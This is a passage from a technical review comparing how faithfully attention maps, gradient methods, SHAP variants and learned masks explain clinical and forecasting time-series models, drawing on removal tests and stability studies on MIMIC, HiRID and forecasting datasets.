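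Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) ran one of the first large comparisons on hospital data in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*. They used 43,005 stays from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, to predict death in hospital. Each record had 164 features over 24 hourly steps, or 3,936 cells.

For each explanation method, the researchers replaced the top-ranked 10% of cells with the training average and retrained the network, then repeated this for 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which suits rare outcomes. The table gives the area under the curve that plots AUPRC against the share of cells removed. Lower values are better because they mean accuracy fell more as the top-ranked cells were removed. The table covers the two most accurate of the five networks, a transformer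 and IMV-LSTM, a recurrent network with built-in attention.

| Ranking method | Transformer | IMV-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.662 | 0.669 |
| Built-in attention | not tested | 0.533 |
| Feature permutation | 0.655 | 0.677 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.655 | 0.668 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.600 | 0.470 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.588 | 0.465 |
| Feature ablation | 0.425 | 0.408 |
| ArchDetect | 0.379 | 0.382 |

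GradientSHAP and integrated gradients beat random order on both networks, though by much less on the transformer. Attention in IMV-LSTM also beat random order but did worse than either gradient method. Meng and colleagues did not score the transformer's attention, so the result provides little evidence about transformer attention maps.

Feature permutation was no better than random for the transformer and slightly worse for IMV-LSTM. This version measures changes in the model's output, so the result does not apply to permutation importance based on error. Shuffling one cell out of 3,936 may have changed the output too little to produce a useful ranking.

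The transformer's AUPRC with all inputs was 0.686, so the random-order score of 0.662 means it lost very little accuracy until almost every cell was gone. Meng and colleagues filled gaps by copying measurements forwards and backwards in time, and they repeated fixed facts such as age at every hour. A ranking could therefore have an important value near the top and still score badly because some of that value's copies were lower down.

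This may help to explain why ArchDetect won on all five networks. ArchDetect sets the whole record to zero, restores one reading, and measures how much the output changes:

$$\text{score}_i=\left(\frac{f(x_i\text{ alone})-f(0)}{x_i}\right)^2$$

The score for lactate therefore depends only on the lactate reading, not on the patient's heart rate. In the two-input example, ArchDetect would detect lactate's own effect but miss the extra risk it adds when heart rate is also high. Because ArchDetect ignores the rest of the record, its rankings probably vary little between patients. ROAR would then remove mostly the same cells from every patient's record, leaving the new network little to recover. ArchDetect would therefore be good at finding informative inputs in the dataset, but it would not necessarily explain one patient's prediction faithfully.

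Meng and colleagues also compared ArchDetect's 50 most important features across the networks. Lactate was on the list for IMV-LSTM, the most accurate network, but not for the other four. The researchers conclude that the weaker networks underestimate lactate's importance. They also argue that the method can be correct only if its lists are similar across networks, because there is only one true set of important features. But if one network gets its information from lactate and another from bicarbonate, a faithful method has to give them different lists.

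### Gradient-weighted attention on MIMIC-IV

*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, March 2026) compared explanations without retraining the models. The models predicted death (137,778 examples), length of stay (220,853 examples) and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood (179,945 examples). The inputs were diagnosis codes and laboratory results, which differ considerably from hourly bedside monitoring.

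The team trained three networks for each task: a transformer, the recurrent network StageNet, and StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet. They used six methods to explain predictions for about 1,000 random examples per task. Gradient-weighted attention requires attention layers, so it applied to six of the nine network-task pairs. DeepLIFT passes the differences between a patient's record and a reference record back through the network, one layer at a time. GIM adjusts the gradients in attention networks, where a change in one component can hide the effect of another. LIME fits a simple linear model to altered copies of the record.

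Each method received a single score, comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). In the two-input example, ranking lactate first would score 0.21 × 0.83 = 0.17, and ranking heart rate first would score 0.17 × 0.79 = 0.13. The table shows how often the method in each row beat the one in each column.

| | Gradient-weighted attention | Integrated gradients | KernelSHAP | DeepLIFT | GIM | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
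| Gradient-weighted attention | – | 4/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/6 | – | 7/9 | 8/9 | 8/9 | 9/9 | 9/9 |
| KernelSHAP | 1/6 | 2/9 | – | 6/9 | 6/9 | 7/9 | 9/9 |
| DeepLIFT | 1/6 | 1/9 | 3/9 | – | 4/9 | 5/9 | 6/9 |
| GIM | 0/6 | 1/9 | 3/9 | 5/9 | – | 5/9 | 7/9 |
| LIME | 1/6 | 0/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | – | 6/9 |

Gradient-weighted attention and integrated gradients did better than random scores in every comparison. DeepLIFT and LIME each did worse than random scores in three of nine comparisons, which is a good reason to test either method on the model in question before relying on it.

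The evidence that gradient-weighted attention is better than integrated gradients is much weaker. If the two methods were equally good, a given method would win at least four of the six comparisons 34% of the time, even if the comparisons were independent. Fan and colleagues describe the two methods as comparably faithful.

The methods differ more clearly in speed. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated gradients were 36% faster than LIME, and gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, so it would take roughly three hours.

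The transformer predicted length of stay correctly only 24% of the time, compared with 59% for StageNet and 58% for StageAttn. Fan and colleagues suggest that poor training explains why gradient-weighted attention did badly on this network. An explanation can be faithful to a bad model, but comparisons between methods become unreliable if the model's output barely responds to its input. Integrated gradients performed best twice, so at least one of those results came from a network that had trained properly.

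The ketoacidosis results are limited instead by the small number of positive cases. The transformer's accuracy of 99.68% and F1 score of 0.094 together imply that no more than about 0.34% of the test examples were positive, so a random sample of 1,000 would typically contain at most three or four. The comparison therefore barely tests how well the methods explain a prediction that a patient will develop ketoacidosis, which is the prediction a doctor would most want explained.

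Fan and colleagues do not state what they replaced removed inputs with, but they released their code through PyHealth, where the default is zero. PyHealth's DeepLIFT also uses a reference close to zero for continuous inputs, so replacing inputs with zero should have helped it. DeepLIFT still did worse than random scores three times, all on networks with attention.

The study concludes that attention "when leveraged properly" is an efficient way to explain predictions faithfully. This conclusion applies only to gradient-weighted attention, because Fan and colleagues did not test raw attention maps, permutation importance or GradientSHAP. In Eggen and colleagues' language experiments, adding gradients improved attention's removal scores by at least 66%, which suggests that raw maps could do considerably worse.

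### Removal tests on electricity and traffic forecasts

For forecasts, researchers usually measure the absolute change in the predicted value instead of the fall in probability. Islam and Fox (2025) used this measure in *WinTSR* on models that forecast the next 24 hours of electricity use or road traffic from the previous 96 hours. They also tested models that predict death from 48 hours of MIMIC-III data. For each explanation, they replaced the top-ranked 5, 7.5, 10 or 15% of cells with random values, or did the same to all the other cells.

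The table shows the results for iTransformer, the most accurate of their five networks, with comprehensiveness before the slash and sufficiency after it.

| Ranking method | Electricity | Traffic | MIMIC-III mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature permutation | 7.0 / 19.3 | 7.2 / 24.6 | 0.42 / 0.57 |
| GradientSHAP | 8.2 / 20.4 | 8.3 / 24.8 | 0.41 / 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.1 / 24.8 | 13.4 / 24.8 | 0.42 / 0.51 |
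| Feature ablation | 10.7 / 16.3 | 9.3 / 22.8 | 0.46 / 0.49 |
| WinTSR | 12.7 / 14.5 | 10.8 / 21.3 | 0.48 / 0.47 |

WinTSR masks each cell, measures the change in output, and multiplies it by the change from masking every variable at that hour. It ranked first overall on all three datasets, and feature ablation ranked second. Both methods alter inputs in much the same way as the test does, which probably helped them. The paper's table has no attention map, and without a random ranking it can't show whether permutation and GradientSHAP beat chance. The permutation method again uses changes in output.

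On the electricity data, integrated gradients had the best comprehensiveness of all 11 methods for iTransformer and the worst sufficiency. This may be because the scores were ranked with their signs rather than by absolute size, but Islam and Fox do not say which ranking they used. Suppose four readings contribute +5, +4, −5 and −4 to a forecast, which is therefore 0. Ranking the signed scores from high to low puts +5 and +4 on top, and the forecast changes by 9 whether those two are removed or are the only ones kept. Ranking by absolute size puts +5 and −5 on top, and the forecast then does not change in either case. The signed ranking therefore does better on comprehensiveness and worse on sufficiency, even though both rankings use the same correct scores.

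The clinical scores are hard to interpret. The table labels them as average falls in AUC, but temporal saliency rescaling, one of the other methods, has scores of 0.83 and 0.91. iTransformer's AUC for mortality was 0.82 and can't fall by more than that, so the scores must measure something else. Permutation, GradientSHAP and integrated gradients are within 0.01 of one another on comprehensiveness, which is too close to rank them.

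### Attention in a 72-step forecast

In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) report preliminary results for explanation methods that include raw attention. They explained forecasts from MOMENT, a large pretrained forecasting model, on data about industrial equipment, exchange rates, influenza-like illness and weather. The model forecast 72 steps ahead, and each explanation ranked the 128 most recent time steps, or lags.

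For each forecast step, the test replaced the top-ranked lags with the dataset average. The explanation passed if this changed the forecast by more than a minimum percentage and by clearly more than replacing random or bottom-ranked lags did. The table gives the percentage of forecast steps at which the explanation passed.

| Dataset | Random | Attention | Integrated gradients | TimeSHAP | Semantic flow |
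|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 13.9 | 21.8 | 83.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 13.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 88.9 |
| Illness | 17.0 | 15.6 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 67.1 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 64.8 | 96.3 |

Attention did worse than random scores on two datasets, slightly better on one and much better on weather. A second test progressively removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked lags and compared the effects on the forecast. On three of the four datasets, including weather, removing the lags with the least attention changed the forecast more than removing those with the most. Integrated gradients ranked the more influential lags higher on all four datasets.

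This is direct evidence against reading raw attention as importance in a transformer forecast, though it concerns one model and none of the data came from individual patients. Removing the lags that attention ranked highest changed the equipment forecasts about twice as much as removing random lags (0.229 compared with 0.115), but removing the lowest-ranked lags changed them even more, by 0.316. Attention may assign similar weights to neighbouring lags, so that both ends of its ranking consist of blocks of consecutive lags. Removing a block leaves the model no neighbouring values to use instead, whereas removing scattered lags leaves some.

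Semantic flow, Li and colleagues' own method, has the best overall results, but its formula reveals a weakness in the test. It measures how far the model's internal summary of the series moves, $m$, each time the input window advances by one step. The score for lag $j$ at forecast step $h$ is

$$S(j,h)=\sum_{a=0}^{j-1}m_{t-1-a}\,e^{-a/s_h}$$

where $t$ is the time of the forecast and $s_h$ controls how quickly older movements lose weight. Every term is zero or positive, so the score can never fall as $j$ rises. A softmax then rescales the scores without changing their order. As published, the formula therefore ranks the lags in the same order for every series and every forecast step. Li and colleagues' example map gives most weight to recent lags, so the ranking appears to run from newest to oldest.

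If their software follows this formula, an analyst could get the same pass rates by always removing the most recent readings, without looking inside the model. That rule correctly ranks the inputs of a model that relies on recent data, but it would give the same ranking, wrongly, for a model that relied on readings from the same hour yesterday. Removal tests of forecasts should therefore include a "most recent first" ranking alongside the random one.

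### Removing learned components

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) removes patterns rather than individual readings. It trains a second network to break a series into components and rebuild it. To test an explanation, it switches off the relevant components, rebuilds the series, and measures the squared change in the original model's output. This should produce more realistic series than replacing readings with zeros.

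Integrated gradients ranked last of 11 methods in a comparison that did not include attention, permutation importance or GradientSHAP. On a transformer that classifies electrocardiograms, integrated gradients scored 0.92 and TimeSAE scored 1.78. On PatchTST forecasts of the same equipment data that Li and colleagues used, integrated gradients scored 1.00 and TimeSAE scored 2.12.

The test may favour TimeSAE because it defines removal as switching off TimeSAE's own components. Rebuilding a series is also imperfect, so the output could change even if the analyst switched nothing off. The scores would be easier to trust if the analyst subtracted the change caused by rebuilding alone and compared the result with the effect of switching off low-ranked components. Integrated gradients did well in Li and colleagues' test and badly in this one, but the models differed as well as the tests, so we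 can't attribute the disagreement to either alone.

### Testing each horizon of a clinical forecast

Islam and Fox average their scores over all 24 forecast hours. This could hide how each input's effect varies across the forecast, which is the most useful information in a clinical explanation. Suppose that removing our patient's latest heart rate moves the ten-minute forecast by 12 beats per minute and the two-hour forecast by one. Removing a recent change in her noradrenaline dose might do the opposite. The average could rank the two inputs equally, although a doctor planning the next two hours would need to know about the drug. Li and colleagues' step-by-step test is a better example to follow.

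Explanations also need to be specific to the forecast horizon. An analyst can compute integrated gradients, GradientSHAP or gradient-weighted attention separately for each future value. But a transformer that produces all its future values in one pass has only one set of raw attention weights for all of them. If the model relies most on heart rate for its ten-minute forecast and most on noradrenaline for its two-hour forecast, a ranking based on those weights must be wrong for at least one of the two.

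Li and colleagues' minimum percentage change would not suit vital signs. A rise in forecast temperature from 37 to 38 °C is a 2.7% change, and a rise in heart rate from 80 to 82 beats per minute is a 2.5% change, but only the temperature change would matter much to a doctor. Dividing each change by the variable's usual variation between patients would allow a fairer comparison.

The "most recent first" control is especially important for vital signs, because the latest value is often a good forecast of the next one. In Joshi and Hauskrecht's model, the latest lactate bypassed attention and supplied about 80% of the forecast in one case. Almost any explanation that ranked the latest value first would do well in a removal test on that model. An analyst could test whether an explanation adds anything beyond that ranking by keeping the latest value of the forecast variable and removing only other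 inputs.

The electricity and traffic series had a value at every hour, so it was reasonable to remove single cells. In a hospital record, it would make more sense to remove a laboratory result together with the copies of it that fill later time steps. The analyst could do this once with the "measured" flags left on and once with them off, to separate the effect of the result from the effect of ordering the test.

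## Whether explanations agree across retrained models, adjacent times and methods

Unlike a removal test, which changes the patient's record and reruns the model, researchers can leave the record alone and recompute the explanation after retraining the model, for a prediction five minutes later, or with a different method. Disagreement alone doesn't show that an explanation is unfaithful, because the model's behaviour may have changed too, or the second method may measure something else.

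### One network trained 1,000 times

Neural networks trained from different random starting values usually differ, even with the same design and data. In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) tested how this affects attention on clinical time series with many variables. They trained 1,000 versions of an LSTM with attention, each from a random start, to predict death and to classify patients by severity. For the same patient, the attention scores varied considerably between versions and were not consistently concentrated on the same variables at the same times. Yadav and Subbian conclude that attention is an unreliable way to explain clinical decisions based on such data.

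These networks are recurrent, so the result may not carry over to transformers. The study's abstract cites visual inspection of the weights as evidence and gives no figure for how much the weights or the networks' accuracy varied.

This finding means that one network's attention map is weak evidence for a discovery about a disease, because another random start might have produced a different map. A hospital that has installed one network needs to know whether that network's map is right, and variation among the other 999 doesn't show whether it is.

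Two heart rates measured at adjacent times carry nearly the same information, so one network can rely on the first and an equally accurate network on the second. Faithful explanations of these two networks would assign importance to different measurements.

If two networks instead respond identically to every possible change in the record, a faithful explanation has to be the same for both. So what a disagreement means depends on how the networks behave:

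| | Explanations agree | Explanations differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Networks respond alike** | Both may be faithful | At least one is unfaithful |
| **Networks respond differently** | At least one is unfaithful | Both may be faithful |

To tell these cases apart, an analyst could make the same changes to the same patient's record for every network, then check whether networks with similar responses also have similar attention maps. For our pneumonia patient, this would take 337 runs per network, one for the original record and one for each of its 336 cells. Testing 1,000 networks would take 337,000 runs, which is little computation compared with training them. The abstract mentions no such test, so the study's main result doesn't show whether the maps were faithful. Unfaithful maps would not be surprising, since different attention weights can produce the same output even within one network.

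Comparing single cells can also exaggerate the disagreement between networks. If one network attends only to our patient's heart rate at hour 20 and another only to the heart rate at hour 21, their maps don't overlap, even though the readings are nearly the same (118 and 116). Adding up each variable's attention over all hours would show whether the networks attended most to the same variables.

### Consistent attention and averaged networks

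Researchers can make attention more consistent without making it reflect the data more accurately. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*, trained networks to identify diabetes from eight years of Korean health survey data, with one record per person instead of a time series. They compared four designs, using either one or 20 attention layers and attention values that were either fixed by the input or drawn from a learned normal distribution to allow for uncertainty about the weights.

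Attention was highly consistent between training runs when the networks allowed for uncertainty. But in all four designs, the variables with the most attention were a poor match for those with the largest effects in conventional statistical tests. Consistent attention can therefore be a poor guide to associations in the data. The mismatch doesn't show that the attention was unfaithful, because the tests describe the data and not the networks.

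*Is Attention Interpretation?* tests attention more directly, on artificial collections of items whose importance was known. Attention often matched the known importance, but it sometimes failed to, even in networks that classified the collections accurately. The paper proposes combining several networks to reduce this risk.

Averaging explanations across models makes sense only if the predictions are averaged as well. For the two networks that each use a different heart rate reading, the average explanation gives half the credit to each reading. This is wrong for both networks, but right for a model that averages their outputs. If the baseline stays the same, the Shapley values or integrated gradients for an average of several models always equal the average of the models' individual attributions, but this is not guaranteed for attention maps.

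### A new explanation every five minutes

In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025), Yadav and Subbian used a transformer, a version of Crossformer, to predict every five minutes whether an intensive care patient will develop circulatory failure within 12 hours. They defined circulatory failure as lactate above 2 mmol/L together with either a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or treatment with a drug that acts on the blood vessels. They trained the model on 23,643 stays from the HiRID-ICU benchmark, and it reached an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.90 for a standard transformer.

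A seven-day stay has 231 variables at 2,016 time steps, or 465,696 cells. Explaining one prediction means scoring every cell, so explaining all 2,016 predictions takes about 939 million scores. Yadav and Subbian point out that there is no clear way to combine these scores into one account of how a patient deteriorated.

They applied 14 methods to two patients who each had more than one period of circulatory failure, and compared the maps by eye. None of the methods showed the Crossformer's own attention. The closest was RETAIN, but it is a separate recurrent network, so its attention can't explain the Crossformer.

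For each patient, the researchers compared two neighbouring time steps during circulatory failure and found that the maps from gradient-based and several other methods changed markedly. They consider this a flaw because a patient's condition should not change much in five minutes.

However, a faithful map can change that fast. If a model simply repeats the latest heart rate, all the credit belongs to the reading at step 199 when the model runs at step 199, and to the reading at step 200 one step later. The two maps share no highlighted cell, although the model followed the same rule both times. Aligning the maps by how long ago each reading was taken would make them identical. A new laboratory result could also change what the model relies on from one step to the next.

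An explanation may change between adjacent times because the predicted risk itself jumped. *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events* (2025) argues that sudden swings in a patient's risk score without new clinical evidence undermine trust and contribute to alarm fatigue, and that standard accuracy measures don't detect them. When a model's risk score swings this way, a faithful explanation should change too, and a smoother one could hide the problem.

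Such a jump is more likely at the steps the researchers examined. Both patients were already in circulatory failure at those steps, and the benchmark task covers only patients who are not, so the model may never have learned what to predict there. Because the paper doesn't report the predicted risks at these steps, it is unclear whether the explanations changed more than the predictions did.

### Maps that are nearly empty before the current step

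Yadav and Subbian also found that gradient and SHAP-based methods assigned most of the importance to the current time step and almost none to earlier ones. They consider such maps uninformative because the maps don't show how early signs led to the failure.

But the model may have relied little on earlier data. Current lactate, blood pressure and drug treatment are enough to establish whether a patient is in circulatory failure now, and they probably predict much of what happens in the next few hours. An analyst could test this by replacing everything before the last hour with another patient's history. If the prediction barely changed, the blank area would be correct.

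A heat map can also hide importance that is spread over many time steps. Suppose the current lactate has a score of 0.10 and lactate at each of the 199 earlier steps has a score of 0.001. On a colour scale that runs up to 0.10, the earlier scores would be almost invisible, but they add up to 0.199, about twice the current step's score. Adding up the scores by hour or by day would avoid this problem.

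### Credit for readings from the future

The study's best evidence of unfaithfulness is that some maps assigned importance to readings taken after the prediction. The researchers masked the model's attention so that each prediction could use only current and earlier readings. If the mask works, changing a later reading can't affect the prediction, so the correct score for that reading is zero. Few tests on real patient records have a known correct answer.

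A method could still give later readings a nonzero score in several ways. An occlusion method replaces a window of readings and assigns the resulting change in the prediction to every cell in it. If the window covers steps 195 to 205, the later cells are also scored for a change that the earlier ones caused. The explanation might also add up the effects on several predictions, including later ones that were allowed to use those readings. Or the mask might fail to block some later readings. Crossformer groups neighbouring steps into segments, so a mask that blocked only later segments would let a prediction use later readings from its own segment.

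A leak should also produce nonzero gradients for the later readings. Yadav and Subbian describe the problem as characteristic of occlusion, ablation (which replaces readings with a baseline) and permutation, and don't mention it for gradient methods. This suggests that the problem comes from how those three methods alter the record or rerun the model.

The researchers say the permutation maps resembled random noise. Their software shuffles readings within a batch of patients, so if the batch contained only one stay, every score should have been zero. One possible cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. If dropout stayed on, the output would vary from run to run no matter which cell the analyst altered. The scores would then be noise across the whole record, including future readings, whose gradients would still be zero. Tiny rounding differences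 could have a similar effect if the plot stretched its colour scale to fit them.

These explanations are speculative, but two quick checks would narrow them down. Running the model twice on the same record would reveal any randomness, and changing only the later readings would show whether they leak into the forecast. The share of credit assigned to future readings would also be a useful score for comparing methods. At step 199, about 90% of the record lies in the future, so a map of pure noise would have about 90% of its credit on readings the model had not received.

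A noisy permutation map may also be partly accurate, because changing one of 2,016 closely spaced readings may barely affect the forecast. Shuffling longer stretches would give a clearer result and take far fewer runs.

### Whether a smooth explanation is a better one

Yadav and Subbian also object to abrupt changes within a single map, criticising FIT because its scores jump from step to step while intensive care measurements usually follow smooth trends. But FIT explains why a prediction changed since the previous step, so its scores should be high when the prediction changes and low otherwise.

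More generally, smooth measurements don't guarantee that a model uses them smoothly. Consider a model that forecasts our patient's next heart rate by continuing the latest change:

$$f=2x_{21}-x_{20}$$

The model forecasts a heart rate of 114 from readings of 118 at hour 20 and 116 at hour 21, which have weights of −1 and 2. If an analyst smoothed these weights to 0.5 each, they would imply that raising the hour-20 reading by four beats per minute raises the forecast by two, when it actually lowers the forecast by four.

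Smoothness therefore tests an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness, unless separate evidence shows that the model responds smoothly. Yadav and Subbian say they see these explanations mainly as a tool for developing and debugging models. A jagged map may be more useful than a smooth one for that purpose, because it could show a developer that the model overreacts to a single reading.

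### Learned masks

The researchers recommend Dynamask and ExtremalMask, which produced smoother maps. Both fit a mask to the patient's record, giving each cell a weight between 0 and 1. Ho et al. (2019) had already used learned masks in intensive care to explain a recurrent network's mortality predictions for two patients.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, introduced Dynamask. One version replaces each reading $x_{t,i}$ with a blend of itself and the average $\mu_{t,i}$ of nearby readings of the same variable:

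$$\tilde x_{t,i}=m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i}+(1-m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}$$

A mask weight $m_{t,i}$ of 1 keeps the reading, and a weight of 0 replaces it completely with the local average. Dynamask starts with some mask, runs the model on the blended record, and adjusts the weights to reduce a total penalty:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda_a\,\mathcal L_{\text{size}}+\lambda_c\,\mathcal L_{\text{jumps}}$$

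The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions. The second pushes a chosen share of the weights towards 1 and the rest towards 0, so that the mask keeps only the readings needed for the predictions. The third penalises rapid changes in the mask over time. The coefficients $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_c$ set the strength of the last two terms. Crabbé and van der Schaar introduce the third term as an optional way to express a prior belief or preference.

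Dynamask's smoothness is therefore at least partly imposed by the method. An analyst could test how much by refitting the mask without the smoothness penalty ($\lambda_c=0$). If the mask stayed smooth, the smoothness would more likely reflect the model. If it became jagged and preserved the predictions much better than the smooth mask, the penalty would be distorting the explanation. Yadav and Subbian don't report this comparison.

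Yadav and Subbian also compare two kinds of map. GradientSHAP gives a separate map for each prediction, whereas Dynamask fits one mask to all the predictions in the stay, so the mask can't change between the explanations for steps 199 and 200. Yadav and Subbian are encouraged that the masks gave high scores to readings shortly before the onset of failure. But such a reading may have scored high because it affected the prediction made at that moment, not because it contributed to a later alarm.

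The local average also causes a problem when hospital records carry values forward. Our patient's lactate of 2.9 from hour 18 fills every cell up to hour 40. At hour 30, the average of the surrounding cells is also 2.9, so masking that cell changes nothing. The size penalty then pushes the cell's weight towards zero, even if the model relies heavily on lactate. Dynamask would be more likely to highlight the hours around 18 and 41, when the recorded value changes.

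Averaging can also include later values. If three successive blood pressures are 120, 120 and 80, a three-step average turns the middle one into about 107. The model's input then reflects the drop one step early, even though its attention can't use later time steps. Crabbé and van der Schaar offer a version that averages only past values, which suits forecasting better.

ExtremalMask learns the replacement values along with the mask and can use patterns from the whole record, so its replacements may be more realistic than a local average. But the learned replacements could be part of why a map is smooth, and the replacement for one reading might reveal information about another reading that the mask is supposed to hide.

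Yadav and Subbian's *Monte Carlo ExtremalMask* (2025) extends ExtremalMask to estimate how uncertain its scores are. It uses dropout to generate many masks for the same record, and favours readings with high scores and low uncertainty. Because the masks varied between samples, they added a penalty on that variation during training. The resulting consistency partly reflects the penalty, as with Dynamask's smoothness.

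### How often the methods disagree

Yeo and colleagues tested several of these methods on the same clinical networks, using 48-hour records from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Their main removal test replaces each top-ranked reading with the patient's nearest other value. The table shows the scores averaged over three tasks and both datasets; higher is better. HyMaTE combines transformer layers with another type of sequence model, and BAT and STraTS are transformers designed for medical records.

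| Ranking method | Transformer | Pretrained transformer | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.051 | not reported | 0.016 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| Temporal saliency rescaling | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.071 |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| Dynamask | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
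| Random order | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

On all five networks, Dynamask did better than random order but worse than integrated gradients. Yeo and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and Dynamask might do better with other settings. Even so, the results don't support the idea that Dynamask's smoother maps are more faithful.

The first two columns show the same transformer design with and without pretraining. Attention's score was 64% lower in the pretrained version, while the score for integrated gradients was only 15% lower. A good result for attention in one trained transformer may therefore not hold if the training changes.

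The gap between two methods can also widen when the same network is applied to different patients. Yeo and colleagues took a transformer trained to predict death on MIMIC-III and applied it to later patients from MIMIC-IV. Its AUC barely changed (0.861 to 0.864), as did attention's score (0.100 to 0.097), but the score for integrated gradients fell from 0.086 to 0.045. Attention scored higher on both sets of patients, although integrated gradients scores higher on average for this design.

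Yeo and colleagues also measured how well each method's top-ranked readings matched signs of organ failure on a standard severity scale. WinIT matched them better than integrated gradients on four of the five networks, but its removal scores were lower on all five. A doctor who chose the more sensible-looking map would usually have picked the one that was worse at identifying which readings changed the prediction.

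Yeo and colleagues also tested whether their explanations change when the clinical network stays the same, which separates instability in the explanation method from instability in the model. Their method trains a selector to pick 64 patterns that matter for a prediction. When they retrained only the selector, the two sets of 64 had a Jaccard overlap of 0.708, so they shared about 53 patterns. The other 11 or so in each set changed because of the explanation method. Studies that retrain the clinical network should also report this kind of figure for any explanation method that involves training or random sampling.

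### What disagreement and agreement between methods mean

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose a model's output is half the standardized heart rate plus half the standardized lactate. A patient's standardized heart rate has been 2 for hours, and her standardized lactate has just risen from 0 to 1.

| Method | Heart rate | Lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
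| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, previous hour as baseline | 0 | 0.5 |

The two variables tie in the first row, heart rate ranks higher in the second, and lactate ranks higher in the third. All three results are correct because they measure different things, respectively the effect of a small change, the difference from an average patient, and the difference from an hour ago. Disagreement is more worrying when two methods estimate the same quantity, such as two approximations of Shapley values with the same reference patients, because at least one must be inaccurate.

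Ho displayed learned masks next to KernelSHAP scores and compared both with clinical expectations. This makes disagreements between the methods visible, but we can't tell from clinical expectations which method is more faithful.

Agreement can be just as misleading. For this linear model, exact Shapley values, integrated gradients and replacing one reading at a time give identical scores if they use the same baseline. All three rank heart rate first with a zero baseline and lactate first with the previous hour as the baseline. Their agreement confirms the calculation but is no reason to prefer one baseline to the other.

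Methods that share a baseline can also all miss the effect of the same input. If every reference patient had had a lactate test, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and KernelSHAP would all give the "measured" flag a score of zero, and a reader might take their agreement as strong evidence that ordering the test had no effect.

A vote among methods has the same weakness. Six of the 14 methods in Yadav and Subbian's second study use gradients or similar calculations to compare a record with a reference, so counting them separately would give one approach six votes. Some methods included in the vote may also be poor, since Fan and colleagues found several too unreliable to trust on clinical models.

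Agreement between methods is more convincing when they have different weaknesses. Suppose GradientSHAP ranks our patient's lactate first, and replacing her whole lactate history with histories from several similar patients also changes the prediction more than replacing any other variable. GradientSHAP could be wrong because of its baseline, and the replacement test could be wrong because the borrowed histories don't fit her other readings, but the same mistake is unlikely to affect both.
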